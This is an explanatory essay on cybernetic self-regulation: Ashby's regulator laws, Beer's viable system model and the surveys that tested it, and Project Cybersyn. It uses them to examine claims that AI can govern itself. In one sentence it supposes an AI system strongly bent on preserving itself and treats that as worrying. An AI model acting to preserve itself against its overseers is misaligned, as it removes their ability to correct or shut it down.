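# What the history of cybernetic self-governance says about claims that AI can govern itself

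## What did cybernetics mean by a system that governs itself?

Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines, living things and organizations. It took shape in the 1940s, drawing on control engineering, neurophysiology and the new theory of information. Its central idea was that a system can hold itself steady by measuring its own condition and acting on the measurement. From the 1950s on, cyberneticians proposed to run companies and then whole economies on this principle, and computer engineers later tried it on their own machines. Some people now make a related claim that AI systems, or the companies that build them, can govern themselves from the inside. Cybernetic theory gives that claim some support, but considerably less than the field's vocabulary suggests.

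Norbert Wiener, an American mathematician, named cybernetics and in 1948 defined it as the study of control and communication "in the animal and the machine". W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, developed much of its theory of regulation. Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, applied Ashby's results to firms and governments in his viable system model, which describes the five management functions an organization needs to survive on its own. Heinz von Foerster, an Austrian-born physicist, applied cybernetics to its own practitioners and asked what changes when the person describing a system is part of it.

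### Feedback

The standard illustration is a thermostat, and Ashby's *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956) used one that keeps a water bath between 36 and 37°C. Ashby used the term disturbances for events such as someone pouring in cold water, a draught blowing across the surface, or someone lowering in a cold flask. The regulator, here the thermostat and its heater, acts to keep the temperature within its limits despite these disturbances. The reference value is the target or limit that the regulator has to hold, here the setting on the dial. Feedback is the loop that connects them. The thermometer measures the temperature of the bath, the heater responds to the reading, the heat changes the temperature, and the thermometer measures it again.

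In its simplest form, the correction is u = K(r − y), where r is the reference value, y is the measured value and K sets how strongly the regulator reacts. If the dial is set to 36.5°C, the thermometer reads 36.0°C and K is 200 watts per degree, the heater delivers 100 watts, and less as the gap closes. *The Agent Use of Agent Beings* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a task over many steps by using tools.

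A regulator of this kind can correct an error only after some error has occurred. The thermostat cannot respond to the cold flask until the water starts to cool. Ashby pointed out that if the temperature never changed, the thermometer would give no information about any disturbance and the heater would have nothing to act on. He later took this up with the engineer Roger Conant in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model* (Conant and Ashby, 1970), which called control by error "primitive and demonstrably inferior" and contrasted it with a cow's response to icy air. Nerves in the cow's skin detect the cold, and the animal starts to produce more heat before its blood has cooled.

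Ashby's test for a good regulator was to run two water baths for a day under similar disturbances and compare their temperature records. The better bath is the one whose record gives no information about the disturbances. Someone supervising a regulator from outside therefore can't tell from a flat record whether it corrected large disturbances or had none to correct.

### Self-regulation and self-governance

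The thermostat is only self-regulating. It uses its own feedback to hold to a reference value it was given, without outside correction. A self-governing system does this too, but it also chooses or interprets its goals, judges whether it is complying with them, and corrects its own breaches. People easily confuse self-regulation with self-governance because a system that needs no day-to-day correction looks as though it is in charge of itself.

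Somebody else sets the thermostat's target temperature, so the thermostat is not in charge. It also can't check whether the bath has actually reached that target. If its thermometer reads two degrees high, the error signal will be zero when the bath is two degrees too cold. Finding the fault would require a second thermometer and somebody with a reason to trust it over the first.

Throughout his book, Ashby wrote, "outside considerations have already determined what is to be the goal". He separated the regulator, R, from a controller, C, that sets its target. When C chooses a target, R produces that outcome whatever the disturbance, and it does the same if C changes the target. Ashby concluded that perfect regulation by R gives C complete control. So the better a system regulates itself, the more control it gives to whoever sets its target, which is close to the opposite of independence.

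A second loop can be added to adjust the first. Wang and colleagues, drawing on Ashby's idea of ultrastability, describe a fast loop that keeps an AI agent near its goal and a slow loop that revises the goal when the agent keeps missing it. The slow loop might split the goal into sub-goals or refer the matter to a human overseer. This comes closer to self-governance, but the slow loop needs its own standard for judging whether the goal is bad or the agent is performing badly, and somebody has to supply that standard too.

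### The law of requisite variety

Ashby also used a simple counting argument to find a limit on what any regulator can achieve. Variety is the number of distinct states a system can take, or of distinct responses a regulator can make. Under his law of requisite variety, a regulator with too few distinct responses cannot hold outcomes steady. *W. Ross Ashby, 1903--1972*, an online notebook on his work, describes the law as a very simple theorem of information theory with "truly profound consequences".

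He set the problem up as a game on a table in which each row is a disturbance, each column is a response, and each cell is the resulting outcome. The regulator selects its response with full knowledge of the disturbance, and the aim is to keep the number of different outcomes small. The law holds if no column contains the same outcome twice, meaning that different disturbances met with the same response always give different outcomes. With r rows and c columns, the regulator then cannot reduce the number of different outcomes below r/c.

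Suppose the water bath faces 12 possible disturbances, cold objects that would lower its temperature by 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 12 degrees. The heater has three settings, which add 0, 4 or 8 degrees. The condition holds, because with the heater on any one setting the 12 objects leave 12 different temperatures. Here is the best the regulator can do:

| Object would cool the bath by | Heater adds | Shortfall that remains |
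|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees | 0 degrees | 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees |
| 5, 6, 7 or 8 degrees | 4 degrees | 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees |
| 9, 10, 11 or 12 degrees | 8 degrees | 1, 2, 3 or 4 degrees |

Four outcomes remain, and no other rule could leave fewer. On any one setting, at most one object can produce a given final temperature. Three settings can therefore bring at most three objects to the same temperature, so 12 objects must produce at least 12/3 = 4 different temperatures. A heater with six settings could cut the number to two, and holding the bath at a single temperature would take 12 settings.

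In logarithms the division becomes a subtraction: the variety of outcomes is at least the variety of disturbances minus the variety of responses. For the bath that is 3.58 bits minus 1.58 bits, or 2 bits, which is four outcomes again. Ashby then restated the law in terms of entropy, the mathematician Claude Shannon's measure of uncertainty, so that it also covers disturbances that are not equally likely. Writing D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome:

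H(E) ≥ H(D) + H(R|D) − H(R)

The middle term is the uncertainty about the response when the disturbance is known. It is zero for a regulator that always meets the same disturbance in the same way, and the lower bound then drops to H(D) − H(R). The condition also carries over, and requires the outcome to be at least as uncertain as the disturbance when the response is fixed.

Later writers often drop that condition. Wang and colleagues state that complete control requires a regulator with at least as much variety as its environment. One of Ashby's tables is a counterexample. It has five disturbances, but two responses are enough to produce the same outcome against all of them, because one response gives that outcome for four of the five. The surroundings often reduce the variety that the regulator has to handle. A tortoise's shell turns many different bites and blows into the same negligible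 disturbance of the tissue underneath. Ashby allowed for such cases by showing that if each outcome may appear k times in a column, the minimum variety of outcomes falls by log k. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* calls this passive reduction "buffering". If insulation made the 12 cold objects equivalent in pairs, three heater settings could limit the bath to two outcomes.

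Ashby applied the law far beyond the table. He noted that people commonly called Hitler's control over Germany total, but that as a regulator Hitler commanded "just 1 man-power, and no more". He added that this claim would have to be tested in the future. The theorem itself is arithmetic and needs no test, but someone would have to test whether a real country or firm meets its condition. That would mean listing the disturbances and working out which of them the surroundings already absorb, which is easier to do for a water bath.

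### The good regulator theorem

The second famous result is about what a regulator must contain. According to the title of Conant and Ashby's paper, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. From this they drew the broad conclusion that building a model was now compulsory, both for engineers designing an airport's traffic control and for the brain.

In their proof, a system S and a regulator R jointly determine an outcome Z, and the regulator is successful when the entropy of Z is as low as it can be. Suppose the regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another in the same state of the system, and the two lead to different outcomes. Z would be more predictable if the regulator always took the action whose outcome is already more likely overall, so this regulator is not the best available. In the best regulator, then, all the actions taken in a given state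 lead to the same outcome, and choosing among them at random adds nothing. Without that randomness, the regulator's action is a function of the system's state, meaning that it takes only one action in each state.

Here, "model" means only that function. Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, wrote that Conant and Ashby's paper may have "the most misleading title and summary I have ever seen on a math paper". He pointed out that the proof lets the regulator see the system's state directly, so a device that only copies its input to its output would count as a model of something very complicated. Harwood (2024), in *A Straightforward Explanation of the Good Regulator Theorem*, added that in some set-ups the best regulator does the same thing in every state and still counts as a model. Conant and Ashby conceded that some optimal regulators are not models, and called those regulators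 unnecessarily complex. They proved a fact about entropy, which does not establish that a good regulator contains a representation of the world.

Several people have since tried to prove something closer to the title's claim. Harwood's *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* (2025) makes a modest repair, extending the result to regulators with imperfect knowledge and to outcomes that are partly random. Wentworth's repair changes the problem more. For example, a greenhouse controller might take readings all night and learn only at dawn which crop it must protect. Suppose it must act optimally and store as little as possible, and any two different states of knowledge call for different treatment of at least one crop. Then the smallest adequate record is the full set of probabilities that a perfect reasoner would assign to the greenhouse's condition. That record deserves to be called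 a model, but the conditions that require it are demanding, and a thermostat meets hardly any of them.

Another line of work is about how much information a regulator must have, and avoids the word "model". *When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling* (2025) explains a theorem that Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd published in 2004. A policy is "blind" if its actions are independent of the state of its environment. For every bit by which a policy reduces entropy beyond the most that any blind policy could, it needs at least one bit of information about the initial state. Earplugs are blind in this sense and still block a lot of noise. Noise-cancelling headphones do better by picking up the incoming sound and producing its inverse.

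Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, proved a theorem that does cover every good regulator. Whenever an agent keeps itself and its surroundings within some set of good states, an observer can consistently interpret the agent as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. But the interpretation may be trivial. A doorstop regulates a door, so the theorem applies to it, yet the single belief an observer can attribute to the doorstop never changes. A detective, at the other extreme, keeps updating beliefs while working through clues. Virgo and colleagues therefore reject Conant and Ashby's practical advice, and see no general reason for designers to start by building a model.

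The case for an internal model is stronger for agents that must cope with many tasks. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reviews results by Jonathan Richens and colleagues showing that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it performs close to optimally across a wide enough range of changes to that environment. If it performs close to optimally across a rich enough family of multi-step goals, it must have learned roughly how its environment moves from state to state. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from good average performance on families of prediction tasks. So a broadly capable AI system very probably contains models of its surroundings. These newer theorems support that claim because they apply to broadly competent agents, and it is a mistake to cite the 1970 paper for it.

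### Where the target comes from

Both classical results give necessary but not sufficient conditions for holding a target. Twelve heater settings don't help if the controller picks the wrong one each time, and information doesn't guarantee success either. *When Bits of Optimization Imply Bits of Modeling* describes a game in which a player tries to match a random string of five binary digits. A player who sees the whole string but always enters its exact opposite has all the information and still does not reduce the uncertainty of the outcome.

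The larger omission is that the theory doesn't specify what the target should be. Harwood repeats an example from Daniel Scholten, who wrote a primer on the good regulator theorem: a thermostat that reliably holds a room at 350°F. The outcome has almost no entropy, so by Conant and Ashby's measure the thermostat is a successful regulator, even though it would kill anyone in the room. The mathematics doesn't distinguish it from a thermostat set to 68°F, because low entropy means only that the outcome is predictable. The law of requisite variety has the same gap. In Ashby's game, the regulator with the most favourable table can force any of the three possible outcomes, but the law doesn't determine which one anyone should want.

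Newer theorems include the goal, but the theorist always has to supply it. *Goal Directed Optimisation Requires Information* (2026) replaces low entropy with closeness to a stated goal. In its example, an agent has to go out suitably equipped for rain or sunshine. Staying at home every day gives the most predictable outcome but fails the task, and an agent that gets the umbrella right 99% of the time must have information about the weather. *Causal Information Exchange as a Necessary Condition for Adaptive Regulation* (2026) treats a yes-or-no challenge that passes through a sensor, an action and a response. If the response is wrong with probability ε, below one half, each link must carry at least 1 − h(ε) bits, where h(ε) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. At a 10% error rate, that is about 0.53 bits. A response counts as wrong if it fails an externally specified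 requirement. Virgo and colleagues write that the observer imposes the set of good states, and they do not expect it to be a physical property of the system.

Survival is one candidate for a target that no outsider has to choose. Virgo and colleagues mention that the good states could be defined as all those in which the system still exists, as some theories of life do. Ashby thought of organisms in much this way, as forms that natural selection has kept because their regulators protect them. The word "viable" in Beer's model also refers to survival. A system that keeps itself going has a goal of its own in some sense, but that goal may not be a good one. A company can survive for decades by selling something harmful, and an AI system that was very good at preserving itself would worry most people more than one that was not.

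A system with ample variety and an accurate model of its surroundings may be able to regulate itself, but this doesn't establish that it can govern itself. That also requires evidence that it picks acceptable goals, and separate evidence that its judgment of its own compliance should be believed.

### Second-order cybernetics

Von Foerster approached the missing goal-setter differently. In 1974 he distinguished the cybernetics of observed systems from the cybernetics of observing systems. The latter became second-order cybernetics, which treats whoever observes, describes or steers a system as part of it. The anthropologist Margaret Mead had spoken of the "cybernetics of cybernetics", and the cybernetician Gordon Pask distinguished the purpose of a model from the purpose of the modeler. Management writers later applied the idea to organizations. Mick Ashby, in *Problems with Abstract Observers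 and Advantages of a Model-Centric Paradigm* (2022), objects that an "observer" with no stated purpose could be anything from a modeler to an auditor, and that this vagueness split the field into a science of regulation and a philosophy. He instead classifies regulators by their models. A first-order regulator has a model of what it regulates, a second-order one adds a model of itself, and a third-order one adds a model of acceptable behavior that works as a conscience. His account of the first order relies on the good regulator theorem as stated in its title, which claims more than the proof supports. The third-order regulator looks self-governing, but its standard also comes from outside, because Mick Ashby equates "acceptable" with the laws and rules of the society in which the system operates.

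## How is Beer's viable system supposed to run itself, and does the evidence support it?

Beer built his viable system model (VSM) around survival, a goal that an organization might have without an outsider choosing it. In *The Viable System Model* (1989), he used "viable" in the dictionary sense, "capable of independent existence". He traced the idea back to 1947, when he was an army psychologist running a unit of 180 illiterate soldiers and began to suspect that individuals and the groups they form follow some of the same rules. While working in the steel industry, he mapped a mathematical model of the brain onto a company that made steel rods. Few people could follow the mathematics, so in 1972 he published a version that described the model in terms of the nervous system. Some readers then called it a mere analogy, and in 1979 he derived the model again from first principles.

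Beer wanted to solve Ashby's problem, which was that customers, machines and suppliers can get into more distinct states than any manager has responses for. His answer was to reduce the variety that reaches managers, increase the variety of their responses, or both. Summaries and reports reduce what reaches managers. Delegation increases the responses, because a hundred foremen can react in more ways than one director. But extra variety in the wrong place doesn't help. Beer pointed out that psychiatrists had a vast number of names for mental illnesses but only a handful of treatments, so the finer diagnoses didn't help them manage the illness.

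### One late delivery, function by function

Suppose a company makes refrigerators at three factories. The northern factory uses 200 compressors a day and has 800 in stock, enough for four days. Its supplier then announces that the next delivery is ten days away, which would leave the factory without compressors for six days and 1,200 short.

System 1 consists of the units that do the organization's actual work, each with its own management. In this company, they are the three factories. *A Test of the Viable System Model* (Schwaninger and Scheef, 2016) describes these units as largely autonomous and concerned with the "here and now". The northern factory's manager deals with the delay first, perhaps by bringing maintenance forward or switching a production line to a model that takes a different compressor. If that works, head office needs to know very little about it.

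System 2 coordinates the units so that they don't disrupt one another. Without it, the northern factory might borrow compressors from the southern one, which would run short a week later and borrow from the eastern one, and the shortage would move around the company. Beer called this kind of trouble oscillation. A shared stock list and a standing rule about borrowing would dampen it without anyone having to give an order.

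System 3 manages the whole company's current operations. It allocates money, staff and materials, agrees targets with the units and holds them to account. The best solution for the company often differs from what suits any single unit. The manager of the southern factory would like to keep its 1,500 compressors because the factory will need them next month. The operations director at head office sends 1,200 of them north because the northern factory's customers can charge penalties for late delivery. This only works if the director hears about the northern shortage in time. Beer's rules require each channel to carry information faster than its source generates it, and a monthly stock report is too slow to meet that requirement when the shortage starts in four days.

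System 3*, the audit channel, lets System 3 occasionally check the units directly. Puche Regaliza (2015), in *Quantitative analysis of viable systems model on software projects*, explains that System 3 can then get feedback from operations without having to trust what the units send. Here the director sends someone to count the compressors, and 400 of the 800 turn out to fit only a discontinued refrigerator. The real shortage is eight days, or 1,600 compressors, which is more than the southern factory's whole stock.

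The audit channel checks the factories' reports, as a second thermometer would check a faulty thermostat. Because it reports to System 3, it protects head office against misleading reports from the factories. It does much less to protect the factories, or anyone outside the company, if head office misleads them.

System 4 looks outward and ahead. Its staff might find that the supplier has been getting less reliable for a year because it is moving capacity to heat pumps, and recommend a second supplier that charges 5% more. The operations director, who has to meet this quarter's budget, objects. Beer expected such conflict and wanted Systems 3 and 4 to adjust to each other continually, with equal variety on both sides. If System 4 is too weak, the company can't look beyond its current operations, and if it loses touch with System 3, its plans become unrealistic.

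System 5 settles what Systems 3 and 4 can't settle between them. It holds the organization's values and identity, so it decides, for example, whether the company competes on price or promises delivery. Beer thought this function often fails because the people in it have usually come up through System 3, and they return to the work they know when something goes wrong in operations. The chief executive spends the fortnight on the phone to the compressor supplier, and nobody decides about the second supplier. Beer compared such an organization to a "decerebrate cat", which kicks when someone prods it but can't plan.

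Beer's system uses algedonic signals for when all this is too slow. These are alarms of pain or pleasure that skip the normal hierarchy and go straight to the top. The company might have a rule that the chief executive gets an alarm whenever a factory has less than two days of usable stock and its manager has not fixed the problem within a day. The alarm can travel quickly because it carries almost no detail, but somebody must choose the right threshold beforehand. The stock figure also has to be right. If it includes 400 useless compressors, the alarm will go off two days late.

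### Recursion and autonomy

The same structure repeats at every level. As Beer put it, "any viable system contains, and is contained in, a viable system". The northern factory has its own production lines (System 1), shift schedule (System 2), plant manager (System 3), and people who should be thinking about next year's equipment and the factory's purpose. The company may itself be one unit of a larger group. Support departments such as payroll don't count as viable systems, because they serve the units that produce the organization's output.

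The VSM is supposed to achieve requisite variety through recursion. Each level absorbs most of its own disturbances and passes up only what it can't handle, so head office never has to match the variety of three factories and all their suppliers. Recursion also lets a consultant ask the same short list of questions at every level. Beer said an experienced user could expect to find about half a dozen causes of concern within a day or so.

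A unit's autonomy has limits. Beer argued that belonging to a larger system always takes away some of a unit's variety, so he called the usual promise to respect a newly bought subsidiary's independence "poppycock". The northern factory can choose how to meet its output target and can bargain over the target, but head office may step in when the company's cohesion is at risk. In the terms of the previous section, the factory regulates itself but only partly governs itself.

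The top level, System 5, also has to get its goals from somewhere. Beer wrote that identifying System 5 was "a profoundly difficult job", because shareholders, employees, customers and environmentalists would all give different answers when asked what business "we" are in. He added that the purpose people see in a system probably reflects the observer. So the VSM includes a place for choosing goals but no method for choosing them well.

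### Necessary and sufficient

Beer claimed that the five functions are necessary and sufficient for viability, meaning that no organization can last without all of them and that any organization in which they all work properly will be able to last. This is a very strong claim, since organization theorists, as Schwaninger and Scheef note, generally claim to know only necessary conditions for success. Beer conceded that dividing up the functions differently might have produced a number other than five.

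Beer's replies to apparent counterexamples are each reasonable, but together they leave very few observations that would count against his model, unless its users say in advance how long an organization has to last and in what conditions. A long-lived organization with no System 4 would seem to refute the first half of the claim. But when people said that any existing organization must be viable by definition, Beer replied that it might not exist for much longer, and that universities and hospitals often "operate at the margins of viability". A survivor with a missing function could therefore be an organization that hasn't failed yet. A bankrupt organization with five healthy functions would seem to refute the second half. To this kind of case, Beer replied that a person dies in a box without air, and that nobody takes this as a flaw in the concept of a viable organism.

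Beer tested the model by mapping more and more systems onto it and checking whether the same structure appeared. He reported successes with firms, government agencies and, in a colleague's work, cells and honeybee colonies. The largest application was in Chile between 1971 and 1973. But he also remarked that every system can be mapped onto any other under some transformation, and recalled Ashby's joke that the Rock of Gibraltar is a good model of the brain for anyone who cares only that the brain takes up space and time. If a determined analyst can nearly always find a mapping, then finding one is weak evidence for the model.

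Case studies have a similar weakness. Schwaninger's *Design for viable organizations* (2006) offered several in support of the necessary-and-sufficient claim. Ten years later, Schwaninger and Scheef wrote that they knew of no published report of an unsuccessful application of the VSM. They also observed that people who write up successful uses often want to convince others of the model's value. Consultants have applied it for decades in dozens of industries, and some of those projects must have gone badly, so a literature without failures can't show how often the model helps.

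Beer compiled his list of applications from memory and whatever records he had, because no one had kept an archive, and he did not claim that they had all produced great change. He proposed a good remedy, a small team of "organizational pathologists" who would rush to any dying organization, try to save it and, if they failed, perform a post-mortem before the people involved could rewrite its history. This would have produced the cases a test of the VSM most needs.

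### The Austrian survey

Schwaninger and Scheef tested the model on a larger sample. They handed out questionnaires at a business congress in Klagenfurt, Austria, and collected 349 complete ones, of which 261 met their quality criteria. Most respondents were senior managers, including chief executives and owners. They rated their own companies or business units on 40 items about the management functions. The items for System 4, for example, covered whether the organization systematically examined its external future and changed its strategy as a result.

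The same managers also supplied the measure of viability by rating their organization's culture on 11 five-point scales between opposites such as open and closed, adaptive and unadaptive, moral and immoral, or modest and arrogant. Schwaninger and Scheef treated ratings near the favorable ends as a sign of viability and did not record whether any organization survived.

Systems 1, 2, 4 and 5 each had a significant positive association with the culture score when the analysis held the other functions, firm size and firm age constant. Together, all these variables accounted for about 49% of the variation in the score. Taken alone, System 3 also correlated positively with the score (about 0.4), but its scores overlapped heavily with those for Systems 2, 4 and 5. Once the analysis accounted for the other variables, its coefficient was slightly negative across the whole sample (−0.06) and more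 clearly negative among the 80 small firms (−0.19).

Schwaninger and Scheef suggested that their questions failed to capture central management because it had moved into team-based and virtual forms. They may be right, but they would surely have counted a positive result for System 3 as support for the model, so this result should count somewhat against it.

A second prediction failed. According to the theory, large imbalances between the functions should damage viability, which is why Beer wanted Systems 3 and 4 to have equal variety. In the survey, the spread between an organization's five scores had no significant effect on its culture, but a higher average score and more strong functions did help.

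Schwaninger and Scheef asked six questions about the audit channel, but the answers did not separate statistically from those about System 3, so they merged the two. The questions ranged from internal audits to sports excursions and coffee with the staff, because the VSM counts informal contact as a way for managers to find out what is going on. The survey therefore provides no evidence about whether independent checks on operations help an organization survive. The other functions did not separate very cleanly either. Schwaninger and Scheef called the fit of their five-function model acceptable, but it scored 0.80 on a common index for which Puche Regaliza's study required more than 0.9.

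A more basic problem with the design is that one person answered both halves of the questionnaire. A manager who is proud of the company will tend to rate its planning highly and call its culture adaptive, and a disgruntled one will do the reverse. This alone would produce a positive correlation, even if planning had no effect. Schwaninger and Scheef acknowledged the problem and recommended using different informants in future.

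Some of the questions also overlap in meaning. An organization that systematically studies its future (System 4) is more or less by definition "long-term oriented" (culture), and one whose members all follow its principles (System 5) will probably strike its managers as "coherent" (also culture). Causation could also run the other way, since a healthy and prosperous firm can more easily afford strategists and training days.

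Measuring culture instead of survival assumes much of what the survey was meant to test. Schwaninger and Scheef cited earlier research that links these cultural traits to long-lived companies. They also argued that a firm with an immoral or irresponsible culture can succeed only until it suffers the consequences, but that claim can't be refuted unless it specifies when this will happen. Their three financial indicators, which covered the previous several years, gave inconclusive results, and they did not pursue them.

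The survey recorded one indicator of survival, the organization's age, though Schwaninger and Scheef used it only as a control. The organizations were on average 53 years old. Age had almost no correlation with the culture score, and none above about 0.1 with any of the five functions. Age is an imperfect measure of viability, because every organization in the sample still existed and a young firm may be perfectly viable. Still, if strong functions help organizations last, we might expect the older ones to score a little higher.

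The functions were also weak in most of these organizations. Schwaninger and Scheef counted a function as strong if it scored above 3 on the five-point scale, and reported that 212 organizations had no strong functions and only four organizations had as many as four strong functions. Their breakdown adds up to 353 organizations, more than the number of questionnaires, so the exact share is uncertain. If a low score means a function is missing, then most of these organizations were surviving without functions that Beer considered necessary. If it means only that the function is modest, the survey doesn't test necessity. In either case, the survey can't test sufficiency, because it included no organizations that had failed.

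The survey shows that Austrian managers who think well of four of the five functions also tend to think well of their company's culture. This is a real finding, since the survey could have shown otherwise. But Schwaninger and Scheef concluded that the claim of the VSM "is justified", and Schwaninger (2018), in *Governance for intelligent organizations*, wrote that the results suggest high confidence in the model. A correlation between two sets of opinions from the same people is not enough to support those conclusions.

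### Other tests

Puche Regaliza used a better measure of success. He interviewed people at 40 technology companies in the Spanish region of Castilla y León about their most recently completed software project, and judged each project by its deadline, cost and quality. Only two of the companies he approached refused. His results agree with the Austrian ones on Systems 1 and 4 but not on Systems 2 and 5:

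| Function | Schwaninger and Scheef: association with culture | Puche Regaliza: association with project success |
|---|---|---|
| System 1, operating units | Positive | Positive |
| System 2, coordination | Positive | Negative, not significant |
| System 3, present operations (with audit) | Slightly negative, not significant | Positive, not significant |
| System 4, outside and future | Positive | Positive |
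| System 5, identity and values | Positive | Negative, not significant |

Puche Regaliza suggested that System 2 showed no effect because the parts of a software project are so closely connected that they need little extra coordination. He also noted that the same few people often performed Systems 3, 4 and 5, which made the functions hard to tell apart. Both explanations are plausible, but he offered them after seeing the results. He called the results "relatively modest" and admitted that his statistical method is reliable only with large samples. He also studied only completed projects at companies with mature processes, so his data left out abandoned projects.

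Two earlier doctoral theses at the University of St. Gallen pioneered this kind of test. Cristina Crisan Tran surveyed start-ups in 2006 and obtained 104 completed questionnaires. According to Schwaninger and Scheef, her results were ambiguous, but System 4 had a significant positive influence on a start-up's viability. Her respondents had severe difficulty distinguishing Systems 3, 4 and 5, understandably, since the founder of a young firm may do all three jobs. The other thesis, which B. Frost completed in 2005, came closer to testing Beer's actual claim. He studied communities of practice at Siemens, groups of employees who share knowledge about their work. He found a strong correlation between the VSM functions and the groups' long-term existence. Schwaninger and Scheef considered the evidence from both theses limited because the data were scarce.

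System 4 has the best record in these studies. Its results were positive in Austria, in Spain and among the start-ups, although the result for small Austrian firms analysed separately was not significant. This supports the advice to watch the outside world and plan ahead, but a manager could accept that advice without accepting the rest of the VSM.

Pfiffner (2017), in *System viability of organizations and the aetiology of organizational crisis*, turned Beer's conditions into a questionnaire and used it to assess 135 institutions. He found a "significant and strong connection" between the absence of those conditions and crises that develop slowly and threaten an organization's existence. Crisis is a much better test of Beer's claim than culture, because it is at least a step toward failure.

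Patrick Hoverstadt, who has written a book on applying the VSM, recommended the thesis but gave its sample as 137 organizations. The thesis gives 135, as does *Predicting Organizational Crisis using the VSM* (2018), SCiO UK's notice for a talk about it. Hoverstadt also reported a correlation of −0.78 between conforming to the VSM and being in crisis, and wrongly described this as predicting crises with "almost 80% accuracy". A correlation of −0.78 means that the two measures share about 61% of their variation (0.78 squared), not that about 80% of forecasts would be right.

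The Austrian survey is a reason for caution about even a correlation of that size. If the same managers judged both the functions and the crisis, their general mood could account for much of it. The crisis may also weaken the functions, rather than the reverse, because a company in crisis often cuts its planning staff and stops coordinating properly. For a convincing forecast, independent assessors would need to score the functions while the organizations were still healthy, then wait several years to see which organizations got into trouble.

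### Ulrich's objection

Werner Ulrich, a Swiss systems theorist, raised a moral objection to the VSM that better data would not remove. According to Schwaninger and Scheef's summary of his 1983 book on social planning, he regarded the model as the epitome of a "cybernetic logic" that incapacitates and dominates people. Ashby's theory shows why this objection has force. A regulator succeeds by reducing the variety of outcomes, and in a firm or a state some of that variety consists of people doing what they have decided to do. A model that treats people as components to steer has no obvious place for their reasons for acting.

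Beer had little patience with the related objection that people have free will. He answered that upbringing and the roles people accept already constrain them, and that an element's function matters to the model, not its identity. He wrote, in effect, that people who find a system oppressive should leave "if they can", and that unless they have properties no replacement could supply, their departure "will make no difference to the viable system". This defends the model as a description of what keeps an organization going, but Ulrich would presumably have taken it as an admission of the fault he was criticizing.

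Michael Jackson, a British systems theorist, and Schwaninger both defended the model. Jackson had discussed the charge that it is hierarchical and authoritarian, but in *Systems Approaches to Management* (2000) he emphasized that the VSM spreads management and control throughout an organization, and that this produces self-organization. Beer's design partly supports this view. The northern factory's manager deals with the late delivery, and head office intervenes only when the whole company is at risk, which leaves the manager more freedom than an ordinary chain of command would. But this is mainly freedom to choose how to meet goals. Ashby had shown that a perfect regulator gives complete control to whoever sets its target, so a company can delegate much of its regulation while head office still sets the goals.

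Schwaninger had responded to Ulrich in a 1989 book on corporate planning. In 2016 he and Scheef set the objection aside because it was deductive and often normative, whereas their study was empirical. A survey can't settle a moral question, but theirs came close to assuming an answer because it counted "moral" and "cooperative" as marks of a viable culture. Ulrich worried that an organization that dominates its members might run very well, but by their definition it would score as less viable however long it lasted.

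Beer's invitation to leave also works less well for countries than for companies, and he meant his model for both. A citizen can't leave a country as easily as an employee of the refrigerator company can look for another job.

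## What did Project Cybersyn achieve in Chile?

Chile gave Beer his first chance to apply his model to a whole country. Between November 1971 and September 1973, he and a mostly Chilean team worked on Project Cybersyn, a system to help the socialist government manage the factories it had nationalized. They never came close to regulating the economy with it. Their telex network, which let people around the country send typed messages, helped the government through a crisis, but it used little of Beer's theory.

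Most of the detailed evidence comes from the historian Eden Medina, who interviewed many of the participants and read Beer's papers. The publisher of her book, *Cybernetic Revolutionaries* (Medina, 2011), describes Cybersyn as "never completely implemented". Raúl Espejo, the Chilean engineer who directed the project, gives his own account in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (Espejo, 2022).

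### Flores's letter

Salvador Allende became president in November 1970 after promising to make Chile socialist by constitutional means. *Rethinking algorithmic regulation* (Medina, 2015) reports that by the end of 1971 his government controlled more than 150 enterprises, including 12 of the country's 20 largest companies. *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* (Medina, 2013), an online reprint of a 2006 journal article, gives a lower count of all the major mining firms and 68 other companies. This count may include only firms that had formally passed into public ownership.

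The takeover was disorderly. Workers sometimes seized factories against Allende's wishes, and fewer than a quarter of the firms the state expropriated in his first year had been on its list. The government replaced the old managers with "interventors" and divided these posts equally among its coalition parties. Some interventors were unqualified or corrupt, and workers sometimes refused to listen to a manager from another party.

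Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer, held the third-highest post at CORFO, the state development agency responsible for the nationalized industries. As a student he had worked for Beer's consulting firm in Chile and read Beer's books. On 13 July 1971 he wrote to Beer that he could now apply scientific ideas about management "on a national scale", and asked for advice. Beer replied that he would give up any of his retainer contracts to work on it. Beer arrived in Chile in early November, charged $500 a day, and eventually made 11 trips of about two weeks each.

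On 12 November Beer explained his model to Allende, who had trained as a pathologist and readily followed the comparison with the nervous system. Beer worked up through the five management functions to System 5, which sets an organization's goals. He had reserved that role for the president, but when he reached it Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). Allende also insisted that the system be decentralized and involve workers.

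The remark was an appealing answer to the question of who should set the goals, but it included no procedure for the people to set them. Allende had also said that companies would "have to conform to the Government's planning". In the team's version of the model, a government appointee called an interventor decided how much each enterprise should produce. A factory could therefore hope to regulate itself only in pursuit of goals that the government or its appointee had set.

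### The telex network

Cybersyn had four main parts, and Beer soon proposed a fifth, the public-mood dials. By the time the government fell, they had reached very different stages:

| Part | Purpose | State in September 1973 | Who used it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybernet, the telex network | Carry daily figures from every nationalized firm to Santiago | Working, and extended beyond industry | The government, regularly |
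| Cyberstride, the statistical software | Detect changes in those figures | Running, but with delays | Staff at CORFO and the state computer company |
| CHECO, the economic simulator | Try out policies before adopting them | Experimental | Its developers |
| The operations room | Show decision-makers the state of industry | A prototype | Nobody, for regular decisions |
| Cyberfolk, the public-mood dials | Send citizens' reactions to the government | A few prototypes at most | Nobody |

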